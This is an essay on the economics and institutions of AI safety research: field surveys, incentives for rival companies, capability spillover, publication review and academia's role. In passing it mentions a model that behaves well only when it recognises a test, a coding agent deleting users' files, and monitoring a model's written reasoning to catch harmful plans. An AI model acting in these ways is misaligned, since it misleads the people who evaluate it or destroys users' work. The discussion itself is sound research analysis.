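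Surveys of the field still have gaps and errors. The 2025 review left out policy and most work on misuse, and each entry got only about two hours of work. A member of AE Studio, a company listed in the review, reported that the titles of its three listed outputs appeared to be invented, although the links worked, and that a listed critique did not exist. The critique's web address looked like a placeholder that a language model had written. In 2022, the collection assembled by Kirchner and colleagues was missing real papers. It first showed a sharp drop in preprints after 2019, but software they trained to recognise alignment papers found so many missing ones that the drop disappeared.

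*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the person who mapped the field for MATS that spring, describes similar difficulties. One name appeared in a senior position at four organisations, apparently because funders often became advisers to the groups they funded. Many websites had only a call to action and a contact address, with no sign of any work since. MATS is expected to publish the results, which should give newcomers a better list, but no public map can include what organisations keep private. For example, Safe Superintelligence, a company with an estimated 50 employees and $3 billion in funding, had published little more than a 217-word statement.

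### Where the work clusters

A record of projects can also show which ideas attract the most people. In the fellowship survey, published in December 2026, Garg tagged each project from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp with research themes. Mechanistic interpretability is the first theme Garg discusses in the findings.

Fellowships offer an early view of the field because their projects often become papers the following year. However, they probably favour subjects that fit into a few months and a modest computing budget, such as interpretability on a small open model. Project tags can also exaggerate clustering when one project has several. SPAR's *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, a plan to detect signs of deception inside a model before it acts, was tagged with alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Another was a search for regulatory precedents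 for screening synthetic DNA orders, so the range is wider than a ranking of popular tags would suggest.

Published work shows the clustering more clearly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists about 770 outputs under 74 agendas, excluding its separate lists for companies. Interpretability accounts for about 26% of them and tests of models for another 24%. The largest agenda, attacking current models to see what they do, has 57 outputs. Sparse coding, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, has 44. Twenty-five agendas have five or fewer. These counts measure papers and posts rather than effort, and a theorist may spend a year on a single output.

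Popular agendas can lose favour quickly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It would instead use interpretability to solve specific safety problems and judge progress by experiment. The 2025 review lists only three outputs under this pragmatic approach, compared with 33 under reverse engineering. If the team is right, many people had been training for less useful work.

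### The case for many small bets

That reversal is also an argument for leaving the field divided. Nobody knows which approach will make very capable AI safe, so perhaps many small groups should keep trying different things. Kirchner and colleagues thought the exploratory state of alignment research might be a strength, since it "helps to avoid ossification". *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* reported in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. A large institute founded in 2018 around the leading ideas of the time would have had to abandon most of its programme, or might have continued with it, which would have been worse.

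Simple arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose ten groups pursue ten unrelated approaches, each with a 10% chance of success, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is 65%. If the groups merged and pursued a single approach, they would have to raise its chance from 10% to 65% to do as well, which would require pooling to be extraordinarily productive.

But the calculation assumes ten different bets, which ten organisations may not make. If the groups share funders, mentors and reading habits, and so pursue only three approaches, the chance of a success falls to 27%. The field then has the disadvantages of being small and divided without much of the diversity that was supposed to justify them. Clustering therefore matters more to the argument than the number of groups. A single institute that deliberately protected ten different programmes would be more diverse than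 60 organisations chasing the same result.

The argument also fails for work with a high minimum cost. If an experiment needs $10 million of computing, ten groups with $1 million each can't run it. Splitting the money makes sense for theory, where one person with an unusual idea may be enough, but not for a large study of how a frontier model's behaviour changes during training.

Finally, one success may not be enough, because making a system safe could require several things to work together, such as a sound specification, reliable tests, monitoring and security against theft. If there are five necessary parts and ten groups each choose one at random, there is a 48% chance that at least one part has nobody working on it. A current public list of who is working on what would let the next group choose that part, and no group would have to merge or give up its own approach.

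## Why competing companies do too little shared safety research

Even if every group knew which safety problems nobody was working on, an AI company might still leave them for its rivals to solve. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like.

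### The argument from competition

Companies in most industries have three commercial reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. Askell and colleagues thought all three might be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge whether a complex model is safe, and sometimes its developer can't either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant who gets an unfairly high risk score from a biased tool. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

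Racing to release first makes this worse. If one company cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually keep cutting safety to beat each other. Askell and colleagues think this is mainly because regulation, lawsuits and the market already make a dangerous drug very expensive for its maker.

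In their model, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, and it remains free to compete on everything else. Its choice depends on what it expects a rival to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival cooperates, the company should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates, and *d* if neither does. Each of the five letters gives a condition that favours cooperation. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, illustrates some of them with other industries:

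- High trust (*p* is high). Each company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside (*a* is high). Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
- Low exposure (*b* is not too bad). A company loses little if it cooperates and a rival doesn't. When the EU required lead-free solder, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that didn't, because the others couldn't sell there.
- Low advantage (*c* is low). A company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation. A manufacturer that ignores the USB standard ends up with a connector that fits almost nothing.
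- Shared downside (*d* is low). Everyone suffers if nobody cooperates. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share the results.

Askell and colleagues then proposed four strategies. Companies and others could correct false beliefs, such as that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. Companies could work together on problems whose solutions would be widely useful, for example by building shared datasets and benchmarks. They could open more of their work to outside scrutiny. Governments, funders and the industry itself could reward high safety standards and penalise low ones, through praise, money, law or early access to new chips.

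Experience in other industries suggests that the last strategy works better when a government backs it. Askell and colleagues note that the nuclear body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a public regulator can punish nuclear operators.

The paper deliberately examines pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. That advantage may be smaller than AI companies assume. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four years later, Anthropic was still worth $1.5 trillion. But a company that believes it must be first will cut corners even if it is wrong.

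### A worked example

Askell and colleagues mostly discuss the precautions a company takes with its own products. Published research adds a problem, because rivals can use it without paying.

Suppose each of four companies can pay 1 to produce and publish a piece of safety research, and each published piece is worth 0.4 to every company. One piece costs 1 and is worth 1.6 to the four companies combined. But the company that pays for it gets back only 0.4, so it won't fund the research on its own.

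| Other companies that pay | Result for a company that pays | Result for a company that holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Holding back always leaves a company 0.6 better off, so nobody pays, although each could have gained 0.6.

Trust alone doesn't help, because a company that is certain its three rivals will pay still gets more by not paying (1.2) than by paying (0.6). Trust matters only once something else has made it worthwhile to pay when the others do.

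Repetition can make it worthwhile for companies to pay for shared research. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and all of them permanently stop paying once any company holds back. A company that holds back then gains 0.6 once but loses 0.6 in every later year. Paying is worthwhile if, each year, there is at least a 50% chance that the arrangement will continue for another. Askell and colleagues agree that cooperation problems are easier to solve when they are repeated, but warn that very fast AI progress could turn the race into something closer to a single round. The companies must also be able to see who has paid, which is difficult when research is secret.

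Cost-sharing is another solution. If the four companies split the cost of one project, each pays 0.25 for something worth 0.4 to it. One company might still stay out and get the 0.4 free, because the other three could pay a third each and still come out slightly ahead. The agreement should therefore say that nobody pays unless all four sign. A company that refuses then gets nothing, instead of a gain of 0.15. A donor could also cover 65% of the cost of every project. Each company would then pay 0.35 for something worth 0.4, so it would fund a project whatever its rivals did.

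A binding rule could require each company to fund one piece of research. If the regulator catches every company that doesn't, any fine above 0.6 is enough to make companies comply. If it catches only half, the fine has to be above 1.2. The companies should welcome such a rule, since each ends up with 0.6 instead of nothing. But the regulator has to define safety research, and companies could meet a loose definition with work they would have done anyway.

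Liability can give companies a reason to fund safety research by making them pay for harm to the public. Suppose each piece of research also prevents harm worth 3 to people outside the companies, and that each company's models would have caused a quarter of that harm. If companies must pay for all the harm their own models do, the research saves each of them 0.75 in damages. Added to the original 0.4, this makes the research worth 1.15 to a company, more than its cost of 1, so the company will fund it alone. But if courts make companies pay for only half of the harm, perhaps because victims can't show which model was responsible, the research is worth 0.775 and the company won't fund it. Courts would have to make companies pay for more than 80% of the harm before one would fund the research alone.

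Counting these benefits to the public, the research is worth 4.6 to the world, but without liability the company that pays for it gets less than a tenth of that. Some useful projects would go unfunded even if the companies cooperated perfectly. If a piece of research were worth only 0.2 to each company, or 0.8 in total, the four would have no commercial reason to spend 1 on it, although the public would gain 3. Only a donor, a government or a court could get such a project funded.

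Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case, because staff and investors often also care how a product affects people. This concern helps explain why companies publish some safety research even when no rule or agreement requires it.

### Safety work that pays for itself

The 0.4 is invented, and some safety work is worth far more to the company than it costs. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Some of its developers saw it as a first step towards supervising much more capable AI. According to Ngo, OpenAI reported that the people rating its models preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times as large. Companies needed no subsidy to adopt a method that improved their products so much.

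Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI systems, replied to Ngo that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. A company whose coding agent deletes files the user wanted to keep will lose customers, so it has good reason to fix the agent.

In his October 2024 post *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage agreed that commercial incentives sometimes encourage safety. But he thought it irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are ambiguous, new, spread across many people, or unlikely but enormous.

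Customers pay little for protection against such risks, partly because they can't see whether they are getting it. If two models pass the same safety tests, but one behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, a buyer can't tell them apart. Research that could expose the difference earns a company little and might stop it from launching a product.

Even perfect liability law can't make a company pay more than it is worth. Anthropic's entire value of $1.5 trillion would cover 1.5% of a $100 trillion catastrophe. Thinly spread harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are hard to attribute to any one company.

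Companies have even less reason to do safety research on systems much more capable than today's, because it may not improve any product for years, and by then the people who did it may work for a competitor.

Safety research that doesn't pay for itself is mostly work on rare, hidden or distant dangers, and on harm to people who aren't customers. Many people in AI safety consider this work the most important. A company can have a large and growing safety budget and still neglect it.

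### Capability spillover

Companies may not share profitable safety work, because a result that makes a model safer can also make it more powerful or easier to sell. This is called capability spillover, and RLHF is the standard example.

Suppose a company has already developed a new training method for its own model. Publishing the method would be worth 0.4 to each of its three rivals, or 1.2 in total, but would cost the company 0.3 in lost customers. The four companies together would gain 0.9, but the company that developed the method does better by keeping it secret.

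Marks, who works at Anthropic, described publishing less than before, partly because some of the work is routine engineering specific to Anthropic's training system or is hard to separate from proprietary information. Some of it also makes models more commercially valuable, and publishing that would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about the commercial race or worry about helping competitors.

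Critics distrust "safety" work because they think too much of it has helped the industry. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade.

The argument is based on the history of OpenAI, where Dario Amodei pushed to build larger language models, partly because safety research seemed to need a model that could discuss human values. Safety researchers also joined WebGPT, a project that let a model look things up on the internet, which they hoped would make it more honest. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

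Geoffrey Irving had already left OpenAI for DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model project in 2020 and later led work on a model trained with RLHF. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said afterwards that a real chatbot needed RLHF. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general language assistant to study alignment. That assistant was a forerunner of Claude.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks it mattered less, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo answers that the much larger model in OpenAI's comparison had received this simpler training, and people still preferred the small one. That is good evidence that RLHF made a better product, but it doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to find RLHF or something equally good. If they would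 have needed six months, safety researchers' work on RLHF sped up the industry by six months at most.

Ngo argues that people who set out to advance safety faster than capabilities often did the reverse and found reasons to believe otherwise, but doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad overall. One common argument was that faster progress now would leave less room for sudden jumps later. Ngo points out that people made this argument for speeding up almost every input to AI, which left little that could slow AI progress later.

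Marks accepts that alignment progress will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, but asks whether the safety gains were worth it. Marks argues that current models mostly don't cause the harm they could, and that many write out their reasoning in a form people can monitor. Ngo replies that most of what has gone well was luck.

This dispute will probably continue, because nobody can know how the past decade would have gone without RLHF. But Ngo's history shows that a project's label is little guide to whether it makes the world safer. A funder has to ask how much each project would reduce danger and how much it would help sales.

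Marks suggests asking whether it would be good for every AI developer to have a given research result. This is a reasonable way to spot work that mainly helps one company beat another, but it doesn't catch spillover across the whole industry. For example, researchers published RLHF openly, and every developer could use it to build a better chatbot.

Some researchers have kept quiet to avoid spillover. Holding back a dangerous idea benefits everyone, but hardly anyone funds it. MIRI made its research secret by default for a time. Jan Kulveit said that in early 2023 a research group in Prague had seen several easy ways to make language models more capable and had written nothing about them. The group got almost no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and raise money, although its funding improved in 2026.

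### Publication review

AI companies usually check research before their staff publish it. Some checking is necessary, because a paper might reveal private data or make a system easier to misuse, and Askell and colleagues accept that companies should keep such information secret. People disagree about how far reviewers also protect the company's sales and reputation.

Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on their readiness for very advanced AI until October 2024. He wrote that so many people reviewed the company's work from different angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy, but for him they had "become too much". Fortune (2024) described this more harshly, reporting that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say. He also left because he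 wanted more independence and to work on other subjects.

A former OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously to Transformer was more critical, describing an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

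OpenAI's economists have made similar complaints. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four people said the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this reluctance had contributed to at least two people leaving, including the economist Tom Cunningham. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's chief economist reports to its head of global affairs, whose job is partly to protect the company's image.

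OpenAI denies suppressing research. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team studies AI's harms as well as its benefits. OpenAI also brings outside economists onto the team part time to lead their own work.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had adopted a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. One current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said they couldn't imagine the company releasing its work on the transformer,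 the design behind modern language models, today. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere.

Much of this testimony is anonymous or comes from former employees, who are more likely to have been unhappy than those who stayed. Brundage and the economists also weren't doing technical safety research. But Marks, who still does technical safety research at Anthropic, describes some of the same commercial pressure.

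Some restrictions have eased. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalled that in about 2018 the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. By this account, the safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal argument, and the resistance came from middle managers rather than top leadership. The same person remembered a general distrust of other AI companies, and said that repeating it was better for one's standing than proposing to work with them. Such distrust makes the first of Askell and colleagues' conditions harder to meet.

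Selective publication can mislead even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a safeguard works for five of the ten teams that test it. If reviewers approve four of the successes and one of the failures, outsiders will think the safeguard works 80% of the time. Other companies may then adopt it instead of looking for something better.

Secrecy may also lead some researchers to leave a company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have made it less attractive. The rules can't be the main explanation, because 60% of those who left in the latest year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which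 also face commercial pressure. Staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere and DeepMind's turn towards products.

Companies could settle part of the argument by publishing how many safety papers they delay or block each year, and for what kinds of reasons. Askell and colleagues recommended explaining publication decisions, and rivals could also use the figures to see who was contributing. Marks favours a stronger measure, requiring AI companies to devote a substantial share of their computing power to research that they make public. This would work like the binding rule in the example, since no company would fall behind by being the only one to publish.

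## Why universities do less of this work than their size suggests

Computing departments in the United States and Canada employ more than 6,600 faculty, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. They also have nearly 17,000 computer science doctoral students, according to the Computing Research Association's survey *Doctoral Programs*. Yet McAleese found only 125 people in university safety groups worldwide, and even five times that number would be small by comparison.

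### Computing power and model access

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Training a frontier model now takes more than 100,000. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent computing power online. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science is "not structured to support" work on that scale, which also needs a team of expensive engineers.

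Four GPUs are still enough for a good deal of safety research. Four H100s, for example, could complete about 70 of TasteVal's 40-hour runs in a month. But four GPUs are too few to train a large model several times to find out which change made it deceptive.

It is also unclear how much extra computing power improves research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports only a modest correlation between an institution's number of GPUs and its citations, and a stronger one between citations and total computing speed. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for language-processing papers. Rich institutions also tend to have famous researchers, so these correlations can't show how much another hundred GPUs would help a small department.

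Model access may be harder to replace. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models, and that other work can seem "less relevant". Some company employees say they have little more access than academics do, but the belief that companies offer much better access has persisted, and people choose jobs based on it.

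### Pay and the move to industry

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2015 dollars, earnings at the top 1% level rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The gap in average earnings was smaller, with men in the sample earning about $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities between 2011 and 2021. Students see the difference early, since an average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

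The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including safety nonprofits. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, so the third of researchers who stayed in universities still wrote about two thirds of the papers.

People who left universities permanently published 65% fewer papers a year afterwards and received more than six times as many patents. Some may already have been losing interest in publishing, so leaving may not explain the whole drop.

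Academic success seems to make researchers more likely to leave for industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that young, highly cited scholars are the most likely to leave, and that their later work tends to be less novel.

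AI safety research doesn't always suffer when a professor leaves a university for a company. A professor who joins Anthropic's alignment team still does safety research, with far more computing power. But the company decides what the professor may publish, and the university loses someone who could have supervised doctoral students for decades.

More new AI PhDs have recently been staying in academia. Stanford HAI counted 362 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022 and 442 in 2024, leaving out those who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. The number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while the number going to industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, so industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

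The change may not last. The Computing Research Association found that the share of new PhDs going into industry, across all computing subjects in a fixed group of departments, fell to 54.8% in 2024 but rose back to 61.4% in 2025. Many academic jobs are also temporary. Of the 113 new PhDs that departments reported hiring in 2025, 57 became postdoctoral researchers, whose posts usually last a few years.

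Professors seldom leave for companies. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, only 7.5% of departures reported in 2025 were to industry, while 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other academic posts. These figures cover all of computing, and AI professors may leave for industry more often. But they fit Akcigit and colleagues' finding that young researchers account for most of the growth in moves to industry.

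### Slow training and an old reputation

A doctorate can take six years, so a student who began in autumn 2026 might finish in 2032. Someone who expects very powerful AI before then has a reason to choose a fellowship of a few months instead. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, described how someone who expects a breakthrough within two years sees writing papers: "We can't be standing around writing."

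Peer review adds more delay, and it matters less than it used to for a researcher's reputation. Gleave said people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. But academics still need publications for their careers. A commenter on the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that this pushes them towards problems they can finish quickly on current models and away from the hardest questions about future ones. The post describes the pressure as healthy because it forces researchers to turn vague worries into solvable problems.

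AI safety has mostly lost its fringe reputation. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' earlier suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no trouble finding students.

Places and supervisors are harder to find. New computer science doctoral enrolments fell by 15% in 2025 in the fixed group of departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, although international applications had risen by 88% since 2022. Most professors who can supervise a student today built their careers while safety was unfashionable, which still limits how many of them know the subject. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so a professor who wants to enter the field depends on a few private donors.

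### What companies and universities publish

Universities look more important in a count of papers than in McAleese's count of people. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington).

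Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "robustness", then used a language model to discard papers that weren't about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories. Each institution received credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

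On this basis the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Although these universities are among the strongest in AI, safety made up only about one in eight of their generative AI papers, compared with one in six of the companies'. Other researchers also cited the companies' work more, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

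Their subjects differ too:

- The companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and increasingly so.
- The universities also work on these subjects but have far more influence on ethics and bias, which the companies have largely dropped.
- Neither group publishes much on what happens once people use the systems. Papers on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'.

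Strauss and colleagues found 22 papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, but none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing Character.AI over harm to teenagers. They found five papers on copyright, the subject of nearly 30 lawsuits.

Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid these subjects because the results could hurt sales or help someone sue them. Academics have less reason to avoid them but can't see user conversations, incident reports or the companies' internal test results. Strauss and colleagues also blame an "ideology" of existential risk for drawing attention away from present harms, but counting papers can't show why researchers chose their subjects.

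The sample has several limits, and they don't all favour the same side:

- It has no Chinese or European universities and no nonprofits, so METR and Apollo are missing.
- Strauss and colleagues added research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not the universities' equivalents or Meta's site. This makes the first two companies look more productive.
- One of OpenAI's main papers on learning from human feedback, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing. OpenAI's recorded total for all generative AI research was only 17,709.
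- Apart from research taken from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, papers had to mention a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". That excludes much academic work on robots, game theory and software verification.
- Companies study their deployed products without publishing the results, so the 4% understates how much they know.

The 6% and 4% are also shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. Only about a quarter of the medical papers counted as safety research.

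### Academic work without the safety label

Universities' contribution could be much larger if ordinary work on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs change), interpretability and verification (proving that a program meets a specification) counts as safety research. Someone who makes image recognition harder to fool may help to control dangerous AI without ever having thought about it.

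An estimate from about 2020 tried to put a number on this. It began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and calculated the share whose work is relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, and *S* is the share that goes into the safety of current systems. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps with the safety of current systems, and *SL* is the part of that safety work that also helps with advanced ones. The estimate then discounted the value of the relevant work by 80%, because the researchers who did it had other aims. Even so, it put academics' contribution at about the same level as the dedicated safety community's, or higher.

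The inputs were guesses, so I'll illustrate the method with invented ones. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, *C* is 60%, *S* is 5%, and *CS* and *SL* are both 10%. The relevant share is 1.1%, or 990 people. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 198 dedicated researchers. About 110 people published dedicated safety research in 2019, so the academics would contribute nearly twice as much as they did.

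The result depends heavily on the discount applied to academics' work. One critic thought that alignment needs such focused attention that people working on other things would seldom help with the core problems, and guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the valuable work. If those 110 people did 70%, the 990 academics did as much as another 47 dedicated researchers would have, which implies a discount of about 95%. The critic still gave the estimate roughly a 30% chance of being about right. Another reader thought the discount for not aiming at the problem might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%, which would make the 990 academics equivalent to about 20 dedicated researchers.

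Readers also questioned whether particular subjects belonged in the total. Verification can prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody knows how to write an exact specification for "doesn't manipulate people". One reader thought more than 90% of work on explaining AI decisions did little to show how models work, because it aimed to win users' trust. Robustness research helps with safety, but it also helps companies sell their products, so some of it would happen anyway.

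A large total can also hide a missing part, since a thousand papers on robustness can't make up for having none on detecting deception.

However, the estimate ignored some of the universities' main strengths. Universities have many senior researchers who can train others, and their professors can influence policy and hundreds of students. Critics replied that few of those professors had useful ideas about long-term alignment, though this objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now.

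The person who made the estimate later decided that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. One of its predictions, that universities would do more safety research over time, has held up well. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine learning conferences has risen steeply since 2019. The value of these papers is still uncertain. Taking a random sample and checking how often Apollo, METR and the companies' safety teams have used the results would be a much better way to decide how much to discount them than relying on intuition.

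### Endowed professorships

Donors could try to bring more of this work into universities by endowing professorships, which pay a salary from invested money indefinitely. Steven, a commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, objected that universities would "happily take the money" and let their professors carry on as before, adding "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most tasks.)

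The objection is convincing for a gift with few conditions, because a department could give the title to someone it already employs and spend the saved salary on a different subject. But academics do respond to money and demand. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 about why researchers in natural language processing were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

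Relabelling is less of a risk if the donor pays only for a new appointment and has a say in what counts as safety research. But the department then has to find someone, and in 2025 computing departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill. When departments explained unfilled posts of any kind, 46% said candidates had turned them down and 21% said they couldn't find the right person. A chair with a higher salary might reduce refusals, though the survey doesn't show whether pay caused them.

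For anyone who expects dangerous AI soon, the slow spending of an endowed chair is a bigger drawback than relabelling. Suppose a chair costs $5 million and pays out 4% a year, which is $200,000 a year or $2 million over ten years. Spent directly, the $5 million would pay for 10 to 17 years of one researcher's work at $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and a donor could fund a team to do that much work within three years. This comparison slightly understates the chair's value, since a professor also teaches and wins other grants, but those benefits mostly come late as well.

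Steven preferred to fund a particular professor's project and compare it with projects elsewhere, which seems better for most donors. The university can still relabel old work in its application, but the donor can read the proposal and stop paying after two years. An endowment makes more sense for a donor who expects the problem to last for decades and wants the subject to be studied even when it is out of fashion.

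### What each sector does best

One commenter on the same post suggested that the safety community should state the problems and academics should solve them, following the example of ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest. A university team won it in 2012 with a neural network called AlexNet, setting off the modern AI boom. Steven replied that people outside universities had made most of the progress on mechanistic interpretability, even though it had been a well-defined problem for years. The post's author pointed out that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's decisions.

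Both sides can find examples because the right place for a project depends on what it needs:

| Sector | Best suited to | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Experiments on unreleased models, large training runs, studies of real use | Can withhold results that hurt sales |
| Universities | Theory, work on small or open models, harms that companies would rather not study, training researchers | Little computing power or access, slow |
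| Nonprofits | Quick, focused projects and outside tests of models | Depend on a few donors and on companies' permission |

Many problems need more than one of these. To find out whether chatbots make lonely teenagers lonelier, for example, a psychologist would need a company's usage records and the freedom to publish an unwelcome answer. A university can offer the freedom but not the records. Partnerships between companies and universities seem to be rare, since Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the two.

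## What competing companies have done together, and the antitrust question

AI companies have worked together on safety for years, mostly in ways that required little sacrifice. Researchers from rival companies write papers together, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and the largest companies fund a joint industry body. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a more ambitious body that would set safety standards for frontier models. Competition law can treat this kind of joint rule-setting very differently from joint research.

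### Papers with authors from rival companies

A joint paper is the easiest way for companies to cooperate, because it needs only a few researchers and their managers' permission. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues). A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. The system learned its goal from these choices, and it learned to do a backflip from about 900 of them.

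The companies contributed people and ideas, and anyone could use the published method. The method, from one of the first joint safety papers, was an early form of RLHF, which became the field's standard example of capability spillover from safety research.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. It argues that people can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful by reading its written reasoning, and that developers should avoid training methods that would make this reasoning less informative. The paper records a shared concern but doesn't bind any company, so a developer that found a better training method could still use it even if it made the model's reasoning unreadable.

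### Testing each other's models

Letting a rival test a model is riskier, because the rival may publish something embarrassing. In June and July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results that August.

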